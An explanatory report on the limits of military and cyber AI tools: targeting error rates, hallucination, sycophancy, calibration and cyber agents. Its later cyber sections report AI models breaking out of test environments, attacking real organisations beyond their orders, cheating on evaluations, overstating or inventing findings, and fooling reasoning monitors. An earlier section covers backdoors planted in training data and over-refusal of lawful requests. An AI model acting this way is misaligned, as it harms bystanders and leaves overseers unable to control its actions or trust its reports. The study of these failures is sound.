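# What commanders and operators need to know about the limits of military and cyber AI

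## Where AI enters military and cyber decisions, and what understanding its limits means

Armed forces and security agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in imagery, rank targets, draft intelligence reports, plan operations, and defend or attack computer networks. Most of this software is used as a decision support system, which gives a person information or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. That person may be an operator, who uses the tool directly (an analyst, a weapons crew member, a cyber specialist), or a commander, who has the authority to order an operation and bears legal responsibility for it. Either can approve a wrong recommendation in good faith if they do not know how, and how often, the system tends to go wrong.

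Decision support systems date to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees, according to Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Saying "AI"*. Current systems learn patterns from large amounts of data. The paper warns against talking about "military AI" as one thing, because a criticism that holds for one type of system may not hold for another. Four types of use matter most here.

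### The main uses

The best-known system is the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform that the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan were then recording more video than analysts could watch, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, described Maven in Al-Monitor (2026) as "essentially an overlay" that combines satellite imagery, other sensor data and reports on troops. Image recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target in the incoming pictures. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

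Maven has spread fast. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands a month later. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. CSIS also quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000. All these figures measure volume and speed, not the share of yellow boxes that were wrong.

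Chatbots for staff work reach many more people. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 as a portal to commercial large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent text. Some of what they produce is false but reads as fluently as a true statement, an error called hallucination. Google's Gemini came first, and ChatGPT and Grok followed in August 2026 with clearance for sensitive unclassified data, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Mazol said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day. He also announced plans to put the models on secret and top secret networks, according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*. The usage figures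 are uncertain, because a day after Mazol spoke, Stanley cited up to 2 million users a week in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, more than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever logged in.

Planning aids recommend how to respond to a situation. Maven's "AI Asset Tasking Recommender", for example, suggests which weapons platform and munition to assign to each target. Accounts differ on how much language models contribute. A former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS said they can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, the model supplied by Anthropic, which helps synchronise Maven's other modules and does not itself recommend targets. The difference matters to anyone judging the output because some kinds of prediction are much more reliable than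 others. The Georgetown research centre CSET points out that physical laws support reliable predictions, such as how far an aircraft can fly on its fuel, but that no accurate models exist for predicting what people will do.

In cyber operations, AI has begun to act through agents, which use tools to carry out a series of actions rather than only answering. Army Cyber Command started building agents in April 2026 for a few jobs, including exploitation analyst and data engineer, and has since mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, wants to use them to run, defend or attack networks, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Agents are attractive because they can save labour. One that an Army team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours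 to 15, its lead developer said in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. But an agent's mistake may already have changed a live network before anyone has the chance to catch it, a chance that the reader of a chatbot's answer still has.

### One recommendation, from sensor to order

Suppose a satellite camera catches what looks like a missile launcher beside a warehouse. Several parties have shaped what happens next before any soldier sees the picture. The makers chose the examples the software learned from. In Maven's case, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, produced image recognition models, Palantir joined the parts into one platform, and Anthropic supplied the language model. A tester measured how the software performed on a particular set of images, in a particular range of weather and terrain.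 A buyer judged that performance good enough and paid for the software. Under a March 2026 order, which Newsmax described in *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), the Army handles Maven's contracts and Stanley's office oversees the program.

The tester may be the weakest of these parties. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the commercial models inside such tools may not have been tested enough for security and reliability. When they wrote, the Pentagon had not yet completed a standard framework for assessing the models.

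Makers can also restrict what customers use a system for. Anthropic insisted on two restrictions, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused them and labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that a federal judge found illegal in August 2026. Such restrictions don't show how often the system errs in the uses they permit.

When the picture reaches the platform, a yellow box appears around the launcher. The operator, an intelligence analyst, confirms or rejects the label. If she confirms it, the launcher is added to a database of possible targets. The journalist Shashank Joshi, whose account of the process appears in Defense One, says this database can hold thousands of entries and that the intelligence staff also keeps "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches the target with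 a munition. Maven's software helps by comparing the available aircraft or launchers on time to strike, distance and fuel. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of the various strikes would be. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff turns the plan into orders for units. In the official US manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), the commander's decision and the assignment of forces make up phase 4 of the joint targeting cycle, and mission planning and execution follow in phase 5.

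In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, a commander under time pressure sees a ranked summary of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only the forces already on station. The system returns one whose munition has a larger blast radius, with a new damage estimate. The commander and the legal adviser weigh the chance that the target escapes against the greater danger to civilians. They reason carefully, but they rely on numbers from the software. A confidence level of 90 percent is informative only if a tester has checked that about nine in ten targets with that score turn out to be real.

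The chain is also getting shorter. Stanley has said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems and now do everything in one. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a single user can pick a detected target, compare strike options and order the strike. The director of the geospatial agency has said Maven can make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that rate, a 20-person cell that did nothing else could give each recommendation 72 seconds of one person's attention. The capacity and staffing figures come from different settings, so this calculation shows only how brief human review could become at full capacity. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

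### What a person can know about a system

"Understanding the AI" can mean three things, and arguments about whether commanders understand their tools often fail to distinguish them. The first is knowing how the system works inside, such as which features of an image push the model towards "launcher" or why a language model chose one word over another. The second is knowing the system's record of failure, which includes its failure modes (the particular ways it goes wrong, with their causes and signs), its reliability (how often it does its task correctly under stated conditions), and its safety limits (the conditions or tasks beyond which nobody has shown that it operates safely). The third is knowing what to do when it fails, including which independent source to check, who may switch the system off, and how to carry on the work without it.

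A soldier who handles an explosives-detection dog can learn how often it fails and what to do about it without knowing how its nose and brain tell explosive from shoe polish. Trials with hidden charges can show him what share the dog misses, and that the share rises when the dog is hot or tired. He can then rest the dog after a set time, bring a second dog, or treat a cleared road as probably clear.

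The same largely holds for a yellow box on a screen. Dogs change slowly, and next year's road will smell much like this year's, but an image recognition model may meet camouflage, snow or a type of vehicle that its training pictures lacked. This difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift, and CSET puts it among the first things a commander should ask about. A failure record from one theatre of war may be a poor guide to another. Some knowledge of the model's inner workings, or at least of its training data, could help a user guess where the record stops being valid. But someone still has to measure how often the model is wrong in fog, because even an engineer who can describe every layer cannot deduce the error rate from that.

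### Following and overriding

Knowledge of limits pays off only if it changes what people do with a recommendation. Four outcomes are possible.

| | User follows | User overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | Correct result | Good advice lost; the typical cost of algorithm aversion |
| **System wrong** | Error goes through; the typical cost of automation bias | Error caught |

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject that output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. A single bad result is not proof of either, because an operator who follows a good system will sometimes follow it into an error that the evidence available to her could not have revealed. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following the system when it is likely to be right and overriding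 it when it is likely to be wrong.

Understanding an AI tool's limits takes more than caution, as a hypothetical example shows. A tool labels the object in each of 1,000 images and gets 900 right. An operator who always follows it also gets 900 right. A second operator knows only that the tool is wrong one time in ten, so she overrides one label in ten at random. Even if she finds the right answer whenever she overrides a wrong label, she corrects only 10 of the 100 errors and loses 90 correct labels, which leaves her with 820. A third operator knows that 80 of the 100 errors are among the 120 images with snow on the ground. He overrides the labels on those images and follows the rest. He corrects 80 errors and loses 40 correct labels, which leaves him with 940.

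In targeting, the harm of acting on a wrong label (W) differs from the harm of rejecting a right one (M). Following the system makes sense only when its probability of being right exceeds W / (W + M). If a strike on the wrong object is nine times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 90 percent. The tool's overall reliability is also 90 percent, so that figure doesn't help the commander decide whether to follow it. But the tool is right about 98 percent of the time without snow and 33 percent with it, so following it makes sense only when there is no snow. The commander has to weigh the harms, but needs someone who has tested the system to supply the probabilities.

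### In the loop and on the loop

Officials usually describe human control by the person's role in the system's decisions. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each action before the system carries it out. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself within set limits while a person supervises and can step in. Eubank says a human is currently in the loop for all the work that Army Cyber Command's agents do, though his staff decides week by week which tasks the agents may do alone. The Army's Project Griffin moves closer to the second arrangement. It is meant to detect intruders on Army networks and respond automatically, within parameters that a human operator has set.

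The two arrangements require different knowledge. A person in the loop judges one output at a time and needs to recognise signs that the output is wrong. Someone who sets limits for an automatic response makes one decision that covers thousands of later cases, most of which nobody will look at beforehand, and so depends far more on reliability figures for each condition the system may encounter.

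The two can also be hard to tell apart in practice. Palantir representatives told Janes (2026) of a possible setup in which a person approves the target and the software connects everything from the sensor to the weapon. A human is still in that loop at one point, but US policy does little to specify what that person must know. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, does not cover decision support systems.

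### Four views and three questions

People disagree about who should be responsible for understanding the limits of military and cyber AI. Some see trained users as the main safeguard, so they want armed forces to teach and qualify operators and commanders on each system's limits. Others argue from engineering ethics that makers owe users a full account of those limits, because nobody can make an informed decision about a risk they have never heard of. A third view, in line with the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, is that forces should field AI quickly and learn its limits in use. The most restrictive view is that for some uses nobody can give users enough knowledge, and that governments should prohibit those uses.

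Much of the disagreement is about facts. Do training, experience and explanations lead people to rely on AI correctly? Can a commander learn from tests how reliable a system will be where the force uses it? Did the people who approved AI-assisted actions in recent operations, from the strikes on Iran to the near-boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026, know enough about their tools for that approval to count as informed?

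## Failure modes and error rates in targeting and intelligence tools

Image recognition software misses some military objects and raises false alarms by drawing boxes around things that are not military. A test report may give a rate for each kind of mistake, but an operator cannot work out from these rates alone how likely it is that the box on her screen is right. That also depends on how common military objects are in the area (the base rate).

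### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a drone photographs a district containing 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military. The detector finds 90% of the military objects and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones. It therefore flags 90 military objects and 495 civilian ones, so only about 15% of its 585 flags are correct. This happens even when the detector works as intended, because civilian objects outnumber military ones by 99 to 1, and a small error rate on the civilian objects produces more flags than a high detection rate on the military ones.

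Now move the same detector to a front line where 20% of the objects are military.

| Of 10,000 objects | 1% military | 20% military |
|---|---|---|
| Military objects flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
| Civilian objects flagged | 495 | 400 |
| Military objects missed | 10 | 200 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 82% |
| Accuracy (share of all objects labelled correctly) | 95% | 94% |

The software's accuracy is slightly higher in the district where most of its flags are wrong. Software that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate there but would find no targets. A single accuracy figure from a vendor therefore gives a commander almost no help in deciding whether to trust a flag.

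If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of military objects the detector finds and *f* the share of civilian objects it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *b* is small, *f* matters most. In the first district, the false alarm rate *f* would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for 90% of the flags to be right.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent. Suppose another sensor with the same error rates checks all 585 flagged objects. It would confirm 81 of the 90 military objects and about 25 of the 495 civilian ones, so about 77% of the twice-flagged objects would be real targets. However, requiring both sensors to agree would leave 19 of the 100 military objects unreported instead of 10. The gain shrinks if both systems were trained on similar images, because both may then misidentify the same bus.

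### Distribution shift in image recognition

The detector's error rates can also change from place to place. An image recognition model learns whatever patterns separate one label from another in its training pictures, which may include the colour of the soil or the angle of the shadows as well as the shape of the object. Over new terrain, these patterns no longer match the labels in the same way, but the model keeps assigning labels, often with no warning to the user.

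A model built with data from one region can perform badly in another. Nicholas Clark, a former intelligence officer in US special operations units, wrote in CTC Sentinel (2025) that he and his colleagues built a model that marks buildings and road junctions on satellite images to speed up making gridded reference maps. When they relied on data from Europe, the model performed "horribly" in North Africa. Similarly, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) write in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that a model trained on images of Houston to spot flooded buildings might do badly in Russia or Germany. They add that operators can sometimes notice such a decline, but not always.

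The size of the loss varies by model. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested detectors that look for surface landmines from drones and ground robots. It scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects or raises false alarms. Every detector scored lower on unfamiliar scenes. The most robust fell from 0.880 to 0.799, and larger versions of a model were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) found the worst losses when a model trained on varied, general images was tested on one narrow setting. A force faces the same shift when it deploys a general-purpose detector in a particular theatre.

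It is hard to find out why a detector got worse. According to *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026), a leading set of aerial test images comes mostly from certain places and periods, which makes the possible causes difficult to separate. Simulation is one way around this, and *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) uses it to change the weather while keeping the aerial view constant. Average scores also hide which objects a detector misses, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) warns that missing a critical object can be far more serious than a small drop in the average.

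An operator may notice possible signs of error, such as flags clustering on one kind of background, a label changing from frame to frame, or flags per square kilometre jumping when the drone crosses into new terrain. To confirm whether the software is making errors, analysts have to label a few hundred fresh pictures from the area by hand, including pictures in which the software flagged nothing, and count both false alarms and missed targets.

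### Stale or wrong input data

A targeting tool can recommend the wrong target even when its detector reads the image correctly. Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks, but the soldiers left two years ago and a clinic moved in. The software correctly detects a building at those coordinates, matches it to the outdated entry, and puts the clinic on the target list as a barracks.

According to CSET, military data is often poor because commanders struggle to get accurate data even about their own forces, sensors cover some places better than others, and there is little data about combat. Better algorithms don't fix this, and Clark warns that an advanced algorithm working on messy data may just provide "a false level of certainty". Training data can also go out of date. Probasco and colleagues note that models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began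 to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

The record behind the recommendation may show signs of this failure, such as an entry with an old date or no date, or several apparently separate sources that all trace back to one report. To catch the error, someone has to find out when a person last confirmed the entry, then compare the entry with a recent image or report from outside that database.

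### Deception and tampering by an enemy

An enemy can also falsify the data. Rosen and Anderson-Samways distinguish misleading inputs during an operation, such as spoofed sensor data, from tampering with the data a model learns from. Tampering can plant a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. They cite research suggesting that such behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including tests in which people attack the system.

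A decoy that fools a camera may not fool radar, so disagreement between sensors is a warning sign. An operator's best check is usually a second, physically different kind of source. Operators have almost no way to detect tampered training data, because the system behaves normally until the attacker's trigger appears. Makers and testers have to look for tampering by tracing where the data came from and testing the finished model, and a later update can make their test results out of date.

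Ordinary error rates are a poor guide to how well a model performs against deception. A 5% false alarm rate measured on randomly chosen images may not hold against an enemy, who looks for the cases the model handles worst.

### Hallucination

A language model builds text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation, which can be false. Clark took the typing exercise about a quick brown fox and a lazy dog, which contains every letter of the alphabet, and replaced "dog" with "cat". Google's AI search tool still described the sentence as containing every letter, although it no longer had a D or a G. The original sentence is so common that it outweighed the changed word. Similarly, an intelligence summary might name a unit's previous commander just after a new one has taken over.

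Measured rates depend heavily on the task. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on difficult questions about law, medicine, research and coding, with two follow-ups each. Outside coding, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and a checking program opened the sources to see whether they supported it. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60% without web search and 30% with it. GPT-5.2 in its "thinking" mode had rates of 54% and 38%. The questions were meant to be hard, so everyday rates should be lower. The checking program agreed with human reviewers on 88% of judgments about whether a source supported a claim.

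Web search removed most of the invented sources but far fewer of the unsupported claims, as the results for research questions show.

| Model | Source does not exist or is wrongly cited | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

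An analyst who only confirms that a cited report exists would miss most of these errors, so she has to open the report and find the passage. If she catches an invented source, she should also start a new conversation, because between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared in later answers.

Obscure subjects are especially risky. Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer questions about things that did not exist, but tended to guess about real things that few people had written about. Intelligence analysts routinely ask about obscure villages, units and people. Foreign languages can add to the problem. On Arabic questions designed to provoke hallucinations, *HalluScore* (2026) measured factual hallucination rates of 25% for GPT-5, 33% for Claude Opus, and over 80% for some other models, including Jais and OpenAI's o3.

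Newer models do better on plain factual questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a benchmark in November 2025 with scores from −100 to 100. It adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for a declined question. Claude 4.1 Opus led at launch with 4.8. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the firm's *AA-Omniscience* ranking with 44. The firm then removed questions that had become too easy, and Gemini 4 Carbon now leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) with 54.

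The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which also include those it declined or answered in part. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% wrong, for a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. The Artificial Analysis figures for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, on the earlier question set, imply a rate of about 86%. A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much. In September the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B, presumably because it declined nearly everything it could not answer.

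Progress has been slower in reducing references to software packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated a 2024 test of how often models make this error when writing code. Five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named. The best model in the 2024 test had invented 3.6%.

### Agreement with the user's own hypothesis

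Chatbots tend to match what a user believes or wants at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose an analyst suspects that a convoy is preparing an attack and asks a chatbot to assess the evidence for an attack. The answer lists the signs of an attack but omits the water trucks that point to a routine resupply. She takes it for a second opinion, although it mostly repeats her own. One likely cause of sycophancy is that developers tune chatbots on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a decision support system could play down collateral damage when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission.

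In 2025, Fanous and colleagues found sycophantic answers in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases, according to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). In 14.7% of cases, the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed. Rates varied widely between models in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025): 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36% for Claude Sonnet 4, 41% for GPT 5.1 and 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini. When the models had a stored profile of the user, sycophancy rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but did not change significantly for GPT 5.1.

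Models that read images can also be sycophantic. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found average rates of sycophantic answers in single exchanges of about 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 17% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude's rate ranged from under 1% on one set of questions to 72% on another, so its average is a poor predictor for a particular task. These studies define sycophancy differently, and their percentages don't form a single trend. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used the same measure for many models and found that all of them supported the user's view more than they opposed it, with no significant change since 2024.

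An operator can test for sycophancy by asking a neutral question in a new conversation, then asking again as if she believed the opposite. If the assessment follows the wording each time, she can't use it as evidence about the convoy. *CheatBench* (2026) uses a similar method on recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5. A user asks for a probability, then asks again after revealing a belief or a financial stake. The benchmark includes only forecasts on which earlier answers had shifted, so its rates don't show how common the problem is. A shift also doesn't always mean that the model is agreeing with the user. Models lowered their estimate of the chance that an AI bubble would burst when the user planned to invest, but in an earlier trial they also lowered it when the user planned to bet on a fall.

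Sycophancy is one result of training a system towards a slightly wrong goal. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe others. A targeting tool could learn to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm, and language models in simulated nuclear crises have tended to escalate under time pressure. An agent may also act outside its orders. If a tool keeps ranking the targets that are easiest to confirm first, operators have reason to compare its list with one that a person has drawn up separately.

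### Confidence scores that do not match accuracy

A system is calibrated when its confidence scores match how often it is right. The image model's score beside a yellow box may not match its actual accuracy, especially over unfamiliar terrain. When a chatbot reports its own confidence, the number is usually just more generated text. Training may explain some of the mismatch. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites research suggesting that models trained to imitate examples tend to be calibrated, while training that rewards good answers makes them overconfident.

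*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that, when answering questions from documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence scores also fall between 90 and 100, so they give an operator little help in choosing which answers to check.

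The gap can be far wider on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved geometry problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it succeeded on only 10.3%. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% for every problem. Research mathematics is very different from staff work, but the result shows that a model can greatly overestimate its chances on problems at the edge of its abilities.

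Accuracy and calibration don't always go together. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 models, and the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, so good calibration is possible, but newer models were not always better. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, a small case study on guessing an author's age, the confidence stated by five of the six models did not indicate which answers were right.

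A unit can check calibration by logging, say, 100 outputs with scores near 90%, using other sources to establish whether each was right, and counting the correct ones. A sample of that size gives the accuracy rate to within about six percentage points. If only 70 were right, the operator should read "90%" as roughly 70% until conditions change.

Calibration cannot make an unpredictable event predictable. Probasco and colleagues compare some questions about an enemy's next move to a coin toss. Watching thousands of tosses shows that heads comes up half the time but does not help predict the next one. A well-calibrated system would give such questions a middling probability, so a high probability is a reason to ask how the system produced it.

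### Safeguards that refuse legitimate requests

Developers build safeguards into language models to block dangerous requests. Military work often involves weapons and violence, so these safeguards can also block lawful questions. The model may refuse outright, or it may deflect by giving a general answer that leaves out the part the user needed. Deflection is harder to notice because the user may think the answer is complete.

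The highest published refusal rates come from EdgeRunner AI, which makes language models for military use and so has an interest in the results. The company's paper, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), tested models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. GPT 5.2 refused 95.2% of them, Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1% and deflected another 12.8%, and DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8%. The company had asked the veterans for realistic questions that a model might consider unsafe, so 95.2% is not the share of ordinary staff requests that GPT 5.2 would refuse. One of EdgeRunner's own models refused 33.8% of the questions and another refused 96.7%.

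Academic researchers got very different results. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study partly funded by the US Navy's research office, tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Refusal rates ran from zero to 1.7%. The researchers had screened out violent content that might trigger safeguards, which lowers the rate. Even so, some models refused questions containing terms such as "engage" or "hostile intent". Neither study gives the refusal rate for routine staff work, and both predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A unit can estimate its own rate by running its typical requests before an operation, and it needs a way to do the work without the model if it gets no answer.

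In *ARMOR 2025*, every model gave more wrong answers than refusals, with average accuracy ranging from 81% to 95%. The models were better at identifying facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values or judging proportionality. A commander can see a refusal and consult a lawyer, but cannot tell a wrong answer about proportionality from a right one just by looking at it.

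## Failure modes and error rates in cyber tools

A cyber agent can draw a wrong conclusion and act on it within seconds on a network that people are using. Its targets are connected to bystanders' systems, so one mistake can reach a company or ministry that has nothing to do with the operation. Afterwards, the commander often depends on the agent's own report of what it did. Analysts can check a claimed hit on a bridge against a photograph, but it is much harder to confirm from outside that an agent copied the right files from an enemy server.

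### Errors in defence

Security software on a large network can raise thousands of alerts a day, most of them false. AI triage tools can sort these alerts so that analysts see only the ones rated serious, but most of those may still be false. The more dangerous errors are the alerts the tool wrongly closes, because nobody looks at those again.

Suppose a network produces 20,000 alerts a day, of which 20 come from real intrusions. The tool correctly closes 98% of the false alerts and wrongly closes 5% of the real ones. Each day, analysts then have about 420 alerts to read, 19 of them real, and one real alert is among the roughly 19,600 that the tool closed. If they recheck 100 closed alerts a day at random, they will find a real one about once every six and a half months on average. Until they find one, the tool will look almost perfect. They would learn more by having colleagues stage known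 intrusions and counting how many of the resulting alerts the tool closes.

Anthropic's first search for break-ins during its own cyber tests missed one because it left out a set of records. The search followed OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed break-ins at three real organisations. In August the company found a fourth in the records it had missed. It then ran a wider search of 481 million records, in which a first filter passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. Anthropic reported in September that this search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

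An intruder's writing can also mislead an AI tool. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's stated reasoning and flag sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed one of the four break-ins, because the intruding model's reasoning led them to treat the network as a simulation. Monitors that block harmful actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

AI can find weaknesses before an attacker does. In a two-week exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used several models to search a staging copy of its own research platform. The models found several real faults, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. But a list of real faults does not show how many the models missed, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a network is secure.

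The speed of attacks pushes defenders towards automatic responses, such as those the US Army plans for Project Griffin. A common one is to cut a suspect computer off from the network. If a tool guards 50,000 computers and wrongly isolates one in 10,000 each day, it cuts off five healthy machines a day. That is a nuisance if all five are laptops, but a serious failure if one is the server that everybody logs in through. The daily average also doesn't show how many machines the tool could isolate at once. A routine software update can make thousands of computers behave in a way that is new to the tool, which may then isolate them all. An enemy who knows what triggers the tool could cause the same result deliberately.

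The threshold from targeting, W / (W + M), applies separately to each machine. Suppose leaving an intruder on any machine does 20 units of harm (M). If cutting off a healthy laptop does 1 unit (W), the tool should isolate the laptop when the probability of an intrusion is above about 5%. If cutting off a healthy logistics server does 30 units, the threshold is 60%. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to make sure they can isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

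### Errors in attack

In one of Anthropic's incidents, testers told Claude Opus 4.7 to break into a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. In four runs, the model attacked the real company instead. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

In another incident, malicious software that Claude Mythos 5 released spread in a way nobody had planned, running on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company that the model had not been looking for, and the model then entered more of that company's systems. Military planners would call this collateral damage, but they can estimate a bomb's blast radius in advance and have no equivalent estimate for malicious software on the open internet. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach by July had not noticed the intrusions.

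An agent may also invent its findings, a form of hallucination. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how a group that the company judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but it also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported obtaining login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This description does not give an error rate, and newer models may do better or worse, but it shows that an agent can break into networks and still report its findings unreliably.

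A report of success can also leave out how the agent succeeded. In July 2026 AISI announced that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which set rules on how a model may reach the answer. Its staff therefore read the transcripts by hand before publishing a success rate. Even so, AISI says only that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating has gone undetected. A unit that counts "mission complete" messages without reading the transcripts has no such check.

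### Success over repeated runs

AISI measures whole attacks on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent must carry out many steps by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take people around 20 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May results below, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports the results for the hardest range, "Zero Energy".

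| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
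| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during its development. Mythos Preview's success rate doubled between two checkpoints with the same name, though ten runs are too few to measure either rate precisely. A commander therefore needs to know which checkpoint the testers ran.

The usefulness of a tool that succeeds 6 times out of 10 depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If attempts were independent, three tries would give a 94% chance of at least one success. A commander who needed five separate operations to all succeed would have about an 8% chance. In a real operation, the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a failed first try may alert the defenders.

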